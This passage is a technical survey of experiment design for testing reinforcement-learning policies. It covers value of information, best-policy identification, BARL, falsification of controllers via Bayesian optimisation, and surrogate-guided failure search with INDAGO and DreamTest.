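When there are many steps, VPI overstates what a single experiment can teach, because it assumes that the tester learns the whole of q, while one transition reveals only one reward and one next state. VPI can also understate the value of a series of experiments. Suppose action X is worth 0.8 or 1.2 and action Y is worth 0.6 or 0.9, each with equal probability. The candidate policy chooses X, which averages 1 against Y's 0.75. Learning only X's value can't change the choice, since even 0.8 is above 0.75. Learning only Y's value can't change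 it either, since 0.9 is below 1, so both experiments have a VPI of zero. But a tester who runs both will find that Y is better a quarter of the time, when X is worth 0.8 and Y is worth 0.9. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) names this short-sightedness as the method's main limitation.

The ranking also depends on probabilities that the tester may not know well. If B has probability p of being worth 5, its VPI is 4p, so it ranks above C only if p is above 1.25%. Few testers could say with confidence whether an untried action has a 1% or a 2% chance of being excellent.

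### Rejecting the nearest rival model

A tester who wants to reach a conclusion with a stated confidence can look for models under which the candidate policy would not be optimal. Al Marjani and Proutiere (2020) call these *alternative models* in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*. They study how to identify the optimal policy, with an error probability of at most δ, in noisy systems with finitely many states and actions where the tester can try any state-action pair.

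Suppose the real system is φ, and ψ is an alternative model with a different optimal policy. Each trial of a pair (s, a) provides some evidence for φ over ψ. The average amount is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(s, a), which is large when the two models give very different probabilities to the possible outcomes and zero when they agree. To distinguish φ from ψ reliably enough, the tester needs total evidence of at least

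kl(δ, 1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ)

which is 2.65 when δ is 5%. This must hold for every alternative, so the best plan divides the trials in a way that provides as much evidence as possible against the alternative that is hardest to reject. If ω(s, a) is the share of trials spent on each pair, the result is

expected number of trials ≥ T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ)

1/T* = max over ω, min over alternatives ψ, of Σ ω(s, a) KL(s, a)

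No method that meets the error limit on every system can need fewer trials than this on average.

Suppose a tester faces a one-step choice and knows that action A earns 0.5. Action B earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, but the tester doesn't know this. In the nearest model that makes B the better action, B succeeds just over half the time. Each trial of B provides on average 0.0201 units of evidence against that model, so the tester needs at least 2.65/0.0201, or about 132 trials. If B's true chance were 0.49, the minimum would be about 13,250. A tenfold smaller difference between the actions makes the experiment about a hundred times longer, although choosing the wrong action then loses only a tenth as much reward.

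Al Marjani and Proutiere simplify the search for alternatives by proving that the policy fails in a model only if changing its action in a single state would improve it. With 100 states and four actions, there are 300 such changes. Finding the nearest model for each change is still hard, because the models in which a given action is best don't form a convex set. In one of their examples, action a1 is best in two models but not in their average. Its worth is 2.51 in one and 1.02 in the other, but 1.67 in the average model, which is below the midpoint of 1.77. The rival action's worth in the average model is exactly the midpoint of its worth in the other two, which is higher than 1.67.

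They therefore replace T* with a larger quantity, U, that has an explicit formula. The matching plan gives more trials to an action when it is only slightly worse than the best one or when the value of its next state varies a lot. Their algorithm, KLB-TS, estimates these quantities as records arrive, uses the estimates to choose experiments, and stops once it has enough evidence. The number of trials it needs is at most proportional to U × ln(1/δ) as δ becomes small, but this guarantee doesn't cover a small, fixed number of trials.

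The lower limit is specific to each system, which matters for any comparison with random sampling. Al Marjani and Proutiere note that choosing pairs uniformly is already enough to match the best guarantee for the worst possible system. An adaptive method can save trials only on systems that are easier than that. An earlier adaptive method, BESPOKE, shows how a guarantee can use up the saving. It begins by trying every pair

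2 × 625² × γ² × S × ln(1/δ) / (1 − γ)²

times, where S is the number of states and γ is the discount factor. With just two states, γ = 0.9 and δ = 5%, this is about 379 million trials of each pair before any adaptation begins. Al Marjani and Proutiere report that KLB-TS needed far fewer trials in their simulations.

### Information about the best trajectory

If states are continuous, a tester can't list all the pairs, and many states don't affect the return from x0. Mehta and colleagues criticise VPI for not distinguishing states that an optimal policy visits from those it never reaches. Their method, BARL, scores an experiment by how much it is likely to reveal about the *optimal trajectory*, the sequence of states that the best policy visits. It assumes that the tester knows the reward function but not the dynamics.

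BARL models the dynamics with Gaussian processes and chooses each experiment as follows:

1. Draw 15 complete dynamics functions that are consistent with the records.
2. Plan the best route from the starting state under each function, which gives 15 possible optimal trajectories.
3. Draw 1,000 candidate state-action pairs.
4. For each pair, calculate how uncertain the next state is now, and how uncertain it would be if the tester knew one of the trajectories.
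5. Run the pair with the largest average difference.

The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, written H. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The score is

H[next state, given the records] − average of H[next state, given the records and a trajectory]

Reducing a normal distribution's variance to a quarter lowers its entropy by one bit. Suppose the next state at one pair has a variance of 0.04, which would fall to 0.01 if the tester knew the optimal trajectory. This pair scores one bit. Another pair, far from every sampled trajectory, has a variance of 0.25 whether or not the tester knows the optimal trajectory, so it scores zero. A tester who tried the most uncertain pair would choose the second pair. BARL draws whole functions instead of predicting the mean, so it also avoids the problem that leaves the falsification loop with nothing to select.

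The table gives the median number of transitions, over five runs, that each method needed to solve five simulated tasks. "Solved" means performing as well as the same planner would with the true dynamics. PETS is a neural-network method that collects its data in ordinary runs.

| Task | BARL | Most uncertain pairs | Same model, ordinary runs | PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through lava | 11 | 41 | 41 | 600 |
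| Pendulum | 16 | 46 | 46 | 5,200 |
| Cartpole | 91 | 121 | 161 | 1,625 |
| Plasma pressure | 96 | not solved | 36 | 300 |
| Robot arm | 251 | not solved | 751 | 700 |

Mehta and colleagues say that BARL uses 5 to 1,000 times less data than other model-based methods. Their median results show a saving of 2.8 to 325 times against PETS. The largest saving, on the pendulum, comes mostly from replacing the neural networks with a Gaussian process, which cuts the data from 5,200 transitions to 46 while the tester still collects them in ordinary runs. Choosing experiments with BARL then reduces 46 to 16. With the same model, BARL needs roughly a quarter to a half as much data as ordinary runs on four tasks, but nearly three times as much on the plasma task.

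The fairest comparison is with the column for the most uncertain pairs, because both methods let the tester start in any state. BARL needed fewer transitions on all three tasks that both solved. On the robot arm, its model was much less accurate at randomly chosen points but more accurate in the places the planner used. This supports the idea that information about the best trajectory is more useful than general information about the system.

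The robot arm result doesn't show that the full calculation is necessary. States and actions on this task together have ten dimensions, so points drawn uniformly would rarely be useful, and Mehta and colleagues drew the candidates from the sampled trajectories instead. As in the car-on-the-hill experiment, they didn't compare BARL with picking points at random near a promising path. BARL took four to seven minutes to choose each experiment on the robot arm, so a faster rule that worked nearly as well would be attractive. Planning the sampled trajectories less carefully hardly affected the results, except at the crudest setting on the robot arm.

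Unlike AE-LSVI in the previous section, BARL has no guarantee about how many experiments it needs.

The trial that gives the most information about the best trajectory also may not be the one with the highest expected improvement. In the three-action example, suppose the tester knows the reward of each possible end state but not which one each action leads to. The best trajectory ends in a state worth 5 with probability 0.1, and in a state worth 1.1 or 1 with probability 0.45 each, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. A trial of C removes 0.90 bits on average and a trial of B removes 0.47, so C scores higher. Under this score, confusing 1 with 1.1 is as serious as confusing 1 with 5.

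### Exploring without regard to the policy

A tester can also look for whatever is new, regardless of the policy or the reward. In *Model-Based Active Exploration* (MAX), Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) train several models on different parts of the records and send the system to places where the models' predictions differ. The score is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two models each assign probability 1 to a different next state, the score is one bit. If both assign equal probability to the same two states, the score is zero, because both predict the same random outcome and more data won't help. MAX can therefore give low scores to noise that would mislead a tester who looks only for unpredictable outcomes.

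Adding a fourth action, D, to the example shows the drawback. D is worth −1, −2, −3 or −4, with equal probability. It can never be the best choice, and only the novelty score gives the tester a reason to try it.

| Action | Error needed to change the policy | Chance of revision | VPI | Information about the best trajectory | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0% | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
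| B | 0.5 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| C | 0.05 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.90 bits | 1 bit |
| D | 3.5 | 0% | 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

MAX is good at exploring, the task it was designed for. In a chain of 50 states, where "left" and "right" have swapped effects in about half the states, it observed every transition within about 15 runs. Two methods that return to new states only after finding them by accident had seen 40% of the transitions after 60 runs. Whether such data help depends on the task. Shyam and colleagues explored with a simulated running robot, then used the learned models to plan two kinds of movement. Random data were good enough for running, but flipping over needed directed exploration. In a maze with a four-legged robot, MAX reached the far end sooner than the other methods, but none of the methods produced a model good enough to plan a task there.

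Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, give a rough idea of what it costs to ignore the reward. They consider a tester who has to start every run from the same state. To find a policy within ε of the optimum for one known reward function, their method needs on the order of

H³SA ln(1/δ) / ε²

runs, where H is the horizon and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If the data have to be good enough for every possible reward function, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1/δ) + S. With 100 states and δ = 5%, this is about 34 times as many runs, leaving aside constants and smaller factors. The minimum number that any method needs contains the same extra term, so a better algorithm can't remove it. In exchange, a tester who later changes the reward can compute a new policy without running more experiments.

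## Searching for unsafe behaviour with a model of the safety margin

A tester may already have a policy and want to know only whether it can break a safety requirement. The policy then stays fixed, and each experiment is an attempt to make it fail.

### What one bad transition proves

A delivery robot must never exceed 3 m/s. A tester sets it moving at 2.9 m/s, applies the action the policy chooses there, and records 3.1 m/s at the next step. This proves that the policy is unsafe from that state, but it proves that the policy is unsafe from x0, where the robot stands still, only if the policy can bring the robot from x0 to 2.9 m/s. If the policy always brakes at 2 m/s, the violation will never happen in use.

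The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes two sets of states. The *forward reachable set* contains every state the system can reach from its starting states under the policy. The *backward reachable set* contains every state from which the system can reach a forbidden one. The policy is unsafe if any starting state is in the backward set. Finding a one-step violation identifies one state in that set, but the tester still has to show that the system can reach it from a starting state.

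Computing these sets requires an accurate model of the system, which a tester who works from records doesn't have. Most methods also compute a forward set that is somewhat too large, so the system certainly can't reach a forbidden state outside the set, but it may not be able to reach one inside it either. According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that use a model to propagate whole sets of states have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems.

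Most testers therefore run whole episodes from permitted starting states, so that they can see the path that led to any violation. From here on, an experiment means one such episode. If the starting state is certain and nothing disturbs the system, one episode is enough to test the policy. A search is useful when something can vary, such as the starting state, the disturbances, the sensor errors or the friction of a joint. The tester chooses these *test settings*, written w, and the policy chooses the actions.

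### From a requirement to a number

Testers often write requirements in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give this example for a simulated car with an automatic gearbox:

G_[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

G means "at every moment", so the speed must stay at or below 120 throughout the first 20 seconds. The safety margin is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. The test settings are the driver's throttle and brake, each specified at a few points in time. With full throttle at the first three of seven points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6. The margin is about 0.4, so the run is close to a violation, which a pass-or-fail result would not show. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the margin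 is about −0.2, which is a violation.

Requirements with several parts combine the margins of the parts. "And" takes the smaller margin, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, use the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 m when its battery is below 30%. Either the battery level b must be above 0.3 or the height h must be below 3, so at each moment the margin is

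max(b − 0.3, 3 − h)

At 25% charge and 3.2 m, this equals max(−0.05, −0.2) = −0.05. If the tester measures charge in percentage points instead, it equals max(−5, −0.2) = −0.2. The result is negative either way, but its size depends on the units. Ghosh and colleagues treat a lower margin as a more dangerous failure, which makes sense only if the parts have comparable scales.

### Choosing the next test

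Their search is a form of *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a probability model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. The model is a Gaussian process, here fitted to safety margins instead of rewards and next states. The search works as follows:

1. Run a few tests with random settings and record their margins.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the margins. It gives every setting w a mean m(w) and a standard deviation s(w).
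3. Find the setting with the lowest score, m(w) − β s(w).
4. If the lowest score is positive, stop, because the model then places the margin above zero for every setting.
5. Otherwise, run the test at that setting.
6. If the margin is negative, stop with a violation. If not, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The multiplier β sets the weight given to uncertainty. With β = 2, a test with a predicted margin of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A test with a predicted margin of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The search runs the second test, even though its predicted margin is higher, because the model can't yet rule out a violation there. If the result is 0.6 and the standard deviation falls to 0.05, that test's score rises to about 0.5. If these were the only two tests, the lowest score would now be 0.2 and the search would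 stop without running the first.

*An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) uses the same kind of model but draws the next test at random, in proportion to its estimated probability of a violation. That probability is about 11% for the second test above and practically zero for the first. A third test, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, has a 16% chance of a violation, but its score of −0.1 is higher than the second test's. The lowest-score rule would therefore still run the second test, while the random draw would pick the third about 60% of the time. The lowest-score rule gives more weight to settings about which little is known, and a tester who hopes to show that the policy is safe has to check those eventually.

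### A separate model for each part

Taking the larger or smaller of two margins puts a kink in the combined margin, but the usual Gaussian-process models assume smooth functions. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate Gaussian process to each part of the requirement. They compute a lower bound for each part, combine the bounds with the same "max" and "min" as the margins, and run the test with the lowest combined bound.

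They illustrate the benefit with an artificial margin, max(sin w, cos w) + 0.65, for w between 0 and 10. The margin is negative only for w between about 3.85 and 4.00, which is 1.6% of the range, so random testing would need 64 tests on average to find a violation. Over 15 repetitions, each starting from five random tests, the search with two models settled on the lowest point after about five further tests every time. The search with one model for the combined margin took more than 35, and in five repetitions it hadn't found the lowest point after 50.

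Silvetti and colleagues found a similar effect on another artificial problem, where separate models cut the average number of evaluations from 55 to 17. Unlike the lower bounds, their method assumes that the parts are independent, because it multiplies the probabilities that the parts hold.

### Results on simulated controllers

Ghosh and colleagues tried the search on three simulated tasks and ran each comparison ten times. In the first task, a car moving at 3 m/s has to stop before an obstacle 5 m ahead, but its sensor can get the obstacle's position wrong by up to half a metre. The tester chooses the sensor reading at each of 100 time steps, so every test has 100 settings. With 250 tests each, the search found more violations than random testing. In its worst violation, the car overran the obstacle by 1.4 cm on average, compared with 0.7 cm for random testing. Compressing the 100 settings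 into 15 to 30 made the search less effective, though still better than random testing.

In the second task, each method gets 200 tests of a neural-network controller for a robot arm. Six settings describe the target's position and small disturbances to the arm's position and speed. The arm must either reach its target or avoid unnecessary rotation. The search with separate models found the most violations, while random testing found none in three of its ten repetitions. If about 0.6% of all combinations of these settings led to a violation, 200 random tests would find none 30% of the time, and finding the first would take roughly 170 random tests on average.

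The third task, mountain car, resembles the car on the hill and has five settings. Ghosh and colleagues tested two learned controllers, again with 200 tests per method, and separate models found far more violations than random testing. On one controller, a search with a single model found fewer violations than random testing, so searching with a poor model can be worse than searching without one. The average worst margin on that controller was −0.54 with separate models and −0.39 with one. The paper gives −0.04379 for random testing, probably a misprint for −0.4379, because it presents the figure as further evidence that the single model did badly.

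These comparisons count the violations found within a fixed budget. Once a search has found a region where the controller fails, it can keep testing there, so a high count doesn't show that the first violation came early or that the failures differ from one another.

Silvetti and colleagues counted the simulations run until the first violation. They used a car with an automatic gearbox and let the search vary the throttle and brake over time. Each search starts with constant inputs and gradually adds points at which an input can change. It chooses both the timing and the size of each change, so it can produce a sudden change without many closely spaced points. The table gives the average number of simulations over 50 runs for five requirements. The last column shows the best of three methods from S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool.

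| Requirement | Silvetti and colleagues | Earlier Gaussian-process search | Best S-TaLiRo method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 160 km/h and engine at most 4,500 rpm for 30 s | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 (random) |
| If engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm for 30 s, speed at most 75 km/h for 10 s | 3.2 | 7.9 | 12.8 (cross-entropy) |
| Same, with 4,000 rpm | 8.5 | 13.6 | 43.1 (Monte Carlo) |
| If speed exceeds 80 km/h within 10 s, engine at most 4,500 rpm for 30 s | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.0 (cross-entropy) |
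| Same, with 90 km/h | 7.7 | 10.5 | 11.0 (random) |

The largest saving is on the third requirement, but even there the method took longer, 9.1 seconds compared with 4.9, because fitting the model takes time and each simulation took only about a tenth of a second. The method would be faster if each simulation took more than about a quarter of a second.

Several of these requirements are easy to violate. Random sampling was S-TaLiRo's best method on two of them and needed only 5 and 11 simulations. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) excludes from its benchmarks any problem that random search solves within 75 runs more than half the time. That rule would almost certainly exclude these two requirements.

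Some tests can't reveal a violation because the requirement doesn't apply to them. For example, a rule that limits the car's speed whenever the engine runs at or below 3,000 rpm holds automatically at higher engine speeds. Silvetti and colleagues use a second model to predict which tests will meet the condition and sample only from those. On a rule of this type, 87% of their tests met the condition, compared with 43% for the earlier Gaussian-process search.

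### When the stopping rule is valid

Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the search stops because the lowest score is positive, then with probability at least 1 − δ no setting in the chosen range violates the requirement. For a requirement with one part, the multiplier has to be

β = B + 4σ √(1 + ln(1/δ) + I)

Here B is an upper limit on the margin function's complexity, as measured by the kernel, σ is the size of the noise in the measured margins, and I is the amount of information the tests have provided about the function. With several parts, B and I are sums over the parts.

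The tester has to know B in advance. If B = 5, σ = 0.1, I = 10 and δ = 5%, the multiplier is about 6.5. The test with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.05 scored 0.2 with β = 2 but scores −0.02 with this multiplier, so the search has to continue. A tester who picks β = 2 because it works well in practice can still find violations, and each violation is real whatever the multiplier. But a positive lowest score then no longer shows that the controller is safe with the stated probability. The experiments by Ghosh and colleagues test how well the search finds violations, and none of them ends with a verified controller.

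The wrong kernel can invalidate the guarantee without any obvious sign. In the artificial example with sine and cosine, the true margin lay partly outside the single model's 95% band, and the search settled on a setting with a positive margin even though a violation existed elsewhere. A tester can check whether about 95% of new results fall inside the predicted band, but this check covers only the settings the search visits, so it would miss an abrupt change in the margin elsewhere.

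Step 3 can also fail when the settings are continuous. The computer then has to search for the lowest score, usually by starting from many random points, and it stops too early if it misses a narrow region with a negative score.

The number of settings is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each test clears a box that covers a fifth of the range of every setting. Clearing the whole space for d settings then takes at least 5^d tests, or 3,125 for five settings and about 9.8 million for ten. The braking car had 100 settings, so 250 tests were enough to find violations but could never have verified the car. Compressing the settings doesn't solve this, because a positive bound then covers only the combinations that the compressed version can represent. Silvetti and colleagues also report that adding points to the input signals increases the number of simulations and the computing time their method needs.

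A Lipschitz constant for the margin can also show that untested settings are safe. Manganaris and colleagues describe a method that samples starting states densely and estimates this constant. If the margin is 0.3 at a tested state and the constant is 10, every state within 0.03 of that state is safe. But a constant estimated from samples can be too low, as it can for the dynamics and rewards.

### Experiments that measure the system

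A tester can sometimes decide whether a policy is safe without provoking a failure. Researchers at Oxford and Eindhoven developed this approach for systems whose equations are known except for a few parameters. The tester first works out the *feasible set*, which contains the parameter values that would satisfy the requirement. Each experiment then narrows down the system's true parameter values, and the confidence that the system is safe is the probability that these values lie in the feasible set.

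Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2016), in *Experiment Design for Formal Verification via Stochastic Optimal Control*, choose inputs so that this confidence rises above 99% or falls below 1% as soon as possible. Their example is

x(t + 1) = ½ x(t) + u(t), with measured output θ x(t) + noise

The system starts at x = 0 and each input is −1, 0 or 1. The requirement holds if the unknown θ lies between −1 and 1. A standard design assumes that the estimate of θ will become more precise but not change. If the current estimate is exactly 1, more precision brings the predicted confidence closer to 50%, so the best plan appears to be an input of zero at every step. The system then never moves, so the experiment provides no information about θ.

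Haesaert and colleagues avoid this by accounting for possible changes in the estimate when planning. With a variance of 0.3 for θ and 0.5 for the noise, one input of 1 reduces the variance of θ to about 0.19 and shifts the estimate up or down by a typical amount of 0.34. Either shift brings the tester closer to a decision, so the plan is to apply an input of 1 or −1. Even so, ten steps with the largest input leave a standard deviation of about 0.12. The estimate must then be at least 0.28 from the edge of the feasible set for 99% confidence, so some systems remain undecided.

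Finding the best plan exactly is rarely possible, and Haesaert and colleagues approximate it with a neural network. A poor approximation makes the experiment longer but doesn't affect the validity of the final confidence, which depends on the equations, the noise model and the initial beliefs about θ.

Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to systems with finitely many states and unknown transition probabilities. Their method predicts how each possible rule for choosing actions would change the confidence C, and runs the rule with the largest gain:

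gain = |0.5 − predicted C| − |0.5 − C|

They compared it with a randomly chosen fixed rule and with random actions at every step. In a small example, the requirement holds if a transition probability lies between 0.369 and 0.75. With ten runs of the system, the designed experiments gave more accurate confidence values than the other two methods when the true probability was well away from 0.369. Near that boundary, all three methods had large errors, and more data could make them worse, because a slight shift in a precise estimate moves much of its probability across the boundary.

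The gain formula also shares a weakness with the falsification loop that uses a Gaussian process, because Polgreen and colleagues predict the confidence from the expected outcome alone. For example, a requirement might hold if an action succeeds more than half the time, and the tester might initially consider every success rate equally likely. The confidence is then 50%, and adding the expected half a success and half a failure leaves it at 50%, so the predicted gain is zero, even though a real trial would move the confidence to 75% after a success or 25% after a failure.

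### Current search methods

Manganaris and colleagues group current methods for checking learned policies by what they can prove. Some compute reachable sets, and others look for a *barrier function*, which proves that the system can't cross from safe states into unsafe ones. Falsification gives no guarantee if it finds no unsafe behaviour, but it works with more complicated systems and needs fewer assumptions about the policy. Its newer forms include searches that use reinforcement learning to lower the safety margin and others that try to activate as much of a policy's neural network as possible.

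The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification tools by how often they find a violation and how many simulations they need. Neither number is sufficient alone. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that the most successful tool in 2019 needed only one simulation on some problems, but only after training. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that the tool FReaK needed very few simulations in the 2024 results but failed on two benchmarks that a rival method solved.

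In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reported that on 14 of 21 competition requirements, a large language model needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools, including one based on Bayesian optimisation. The language model proposes one test at a time, based on the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier tests. On six requirements, its first test typically found a violation. A Gaussian process that starts without data can't do this, because it has no information that "throttle" makes a car go faster. The benchmarks have been public for years, so the result may partly reflect the model's exposure to them in training. The result also doesn't show how well the method works when the settings are 100 sensor errors whose names give no hint about which combination is dangerous.

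## Predicting failures of deep reinforcement learning policies

Records from a policy's training can also help developers choose where to test it. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that learns by trial and error over thousands of simulated episodes. Developers usually vary each episode's starting conditions, called its *configuration*, and the training log records when the policy failed. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) describes INDAGO, a tool that uses this log to choose tests. As in the previous section, the policy stays fixed during testing and an experiment is one complete episode.

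### From a training log to a test

INDAGO works as follows:

1. Label the configuration of each training episode "fail" or "pass".
2. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the policy acts almost at random and often fails whatever the configuration.
3. Train a surrogate, here a small neural network, to predict the label from the configuration.
4. Search for a new configuration with a high predicted chance of failure.
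5. Run the finished policy on that configuration to see whether it really fails.

The tester repeats steps 4 and 5 for each new test. The search uses only the surrogate, so it can evaluate many configurations for each one the tester runs.

Biagiola and Tonella tested INDAGO on three simulated tasks. In Parking, a car has to reach a given space without hitting parked cars. In Humanoid, a two-legged robot has to stay upright for 300 steps. In Driving, a car has to follow a winding track using camera images. A configuration consists of 24 numbers in each of the car tasks and 47 in Humanoid. Each policy trained until it had passed 100 episodes in a row, so failures were rare by the end of training.

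The logs contained only about 200 late failures per task. A surrogate that always predicted a pass would be right most of the time, so the training gives failures more weight. With 200 failures among 6,000 episodes, for example, each failure counts 29 times as much as each pass. The surrogates were still not very accurate. In Parking, 24% of the configurations they flagged were recorded failures, and they caught only 17% of all recorded failures. Biagiola and Tonella chose surrogates mainly by precision, the share of flagged configurations that are failures, because false alarms misdirect the search. Choosing by precision suits a tester who wants to find some failures, but not one who wants evidence that none exist.

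INDAGO can search by *hill climbing*, which makes small changes to one configuration and keeps the version predicted most likely to fail, or with a *genetic algorithm*, which does the same with a whole population and swaps parts between configurations. Both work best when they start from training failures and change the number that most affects the prediction. For example, the finished policy may have learned to park beside another car but may still fail if the search also turns the policy's car to face the wrong way.

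The table gives the average number of failures per 100 configurations over ten repetitions. The second row shows an earlier method by Uesato and colleagues, which draws many random configurations and runs the one with the highest predicted failure.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction in a random set | 13 | 1 | 5 |
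| Hill climbing from training failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from training failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella say that hill climbing finds 50% more failures than the earlier method, but the rounded counts in the table give 42%. The last row gives the results of running the old failures again, with no surrogate or search. This exposed more failures than either version of INDAGO in Parking and did about as well as hill climbing in Driving.

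Replay stops working when the finished policy has overcome its old failures. To test this case, Biagiola and Tonella trained new policies on easier configurations and started hill climbing from random configurations. They also replaced the pass-or-fail labels with a measure of how close each episode came to failure, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. This version found 3, 12 and 10 failures on the three tasks, while replay found 1, 1 and 2. The measure has to suit the task. In Parking, episode length did no better than the pass-or-fail labels, perhaps because a long episode may only mean that the car started far from its space.

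### Simulating the episode inside the surrogate

INDAGO's surrogate learns only from configurations and outcomes, but a training log can also contain every observation, action and reward. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to train a *world model*, which predicts an episode step by step.

Their surrogate, DreamTest, turns a configuration into an initial internal state. At each step it predicts the policy's next action, updates the state, and estimates the chance that the episode ends there and the chance that it ends in failure. It never runs the simulator or the policy itself. It imagines several versions of the episode and averages their scores, where the score of one version is

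Σ P(episode ends at step t) × P(failure if it ends at step t)

Suppose an imagined episode has a 50% chance of ending at step 10, where the predicted chance of failure is 0.8. Otherwise it ends at step 20, where the predicted chance of failure is 0.2. The episode's score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The scores are not reliable probabilities, because training oversamples failures, but only their order matters for the search.

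Xu and colleagues used INDAGO's three tasks but called the Driving task DonkeyCar. They measured each surrogate by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged configurations that really fail, averaged over all flagging thresholds. A perfect ranking gets a score of 1, and a random ranking gets a score equal to the failure rate.

Imagining the episode helped most in DonkeyCar. When the researchers kept the trained world model but predicted failure directly from the configuration, the score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar but only from 0.210 to 0.205 in Humanoid. A likely reason is that the robot's initial pose largely determines whether it will fall, while a driving failure depends on how the car handles each bend.

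### Labels that describe an earlier policy

A training log records how the policy performed at the time, but the policy keeps changing until training ends. Xu and colleagues report that earlier evaluations of these surrogates treated the old labels as correct. They reran most of the logged configurations with the finished policy and compared the results.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
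| Configurations rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Recorded as fail, now pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Recorded as pass, now fail | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Failure rate, old labels | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate, new labels | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
| DreamTest's lead over the best rival, old labels | 111% | 18% | 49% |
| DreamTest's lead over the best rival, new labels | 97% | 12% | 39% |

Only 2% to 10% of the labels changed, but most labels are passes. Based on the failure rates, roughly 60% of the recorded failures in Parking and Humanoid, and 38% in DonkeyCar, passed when rerun. Age doesn't explain all of these changes. Biagiola and Tonella note that the Humanoid and driving simulators are partly random, so the same configuration can pass on one run and fail on the next. In both tasks, about as many labels changed from pass to fail as from fail to pass, which suggests that chance played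 a large part. Parking is the clearest case of a policy that learned to handle configurations it used to fail.

With the new labels, DreamTest is still the most accurate surrogate on all three tasks, but its lead is smaller. In Humanoid, its lead over the next most accurate surrogate could be due to chance.

The old labels distort a surrogate's measured accuracy but not INDAGO's failure counts, because Biagiola and Tonella ran every selected configuration with the finished policy. The correction applies only to the evaluation, so the surrogates still learn from the old labels. Updating the labels takes experiments, and rerunning just the 132 recorded failures in Parking would take more than twice the 50 runs that each method had for finding new failures.

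### Searches that find old failures again

A search that starts from known failures may return those same failures. The surrogate was trained on these configurations, so it tends to score them highly, and a genetic algorithm keeps its highest-scoring configurations from one round to the next. In DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm with DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, of which 33 were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new.

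INDAGO found its 42 failures per 100 in Driving with the same kind of search. That count includes any copies, and it is unknown how many were new.

Xu and colleagues therefore count only *novel failures*, whose configurations differ from that of every recorded failure in at least one number after rounding to four decimal places. Replay scores zero by this definition. The table gives the average number of novel failures in 50 runs.

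| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten DreamTest models, best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Ten models of the best other type, best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| One DreamTest model, best search | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Random configurations | under 1 | at most 4 | under 1 |

The gain over the best other type of surrogate is 29% in Parking, 22% in Humanoid and 79% in DonkeyCar, although the Humanoid difference could be due to chance. Averaging ten models accounts for much of DreamTest's total. Training one world model takes 20 minutes to an hour, so training ten takes up to ten hours.

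The choice of search matters as much as the surrogate. With DreamTest in Parking, hill climbing found 14.5 novel failures, while ranking 3,000 random configurations found 6.6. In DonkeyCar, ranking found 12.2 and hill climbing found 4.7. Hill climbing also took 30 to 40 hours in DonkeyCar because it repeatedly failed to construct valid roads, while ranking took about half an hour. A tester with a new task wouldn't know in advance which search to use, so the best results in the table are somewhat optimistic.

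The accuracy figures for DonkeyCar may also be too high for new tracks, because the logged tracks are not typical of what the generator produces. The finished policy failed on 12.8% of the logged tracks but on fewer than 2% of randomly generated ones.

### Counting different kinds of failure

A small change to a known failure can count as novel and still lead to the same crash. To measure variety, Biagiola and Tonella record the path of each failed episode, such as the car's position over time, and group similar paths into clusters. They then calculate two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of clusters in which a method found at least one failure. *Entropy* measures how evenly its failures are spread over the k clusters:

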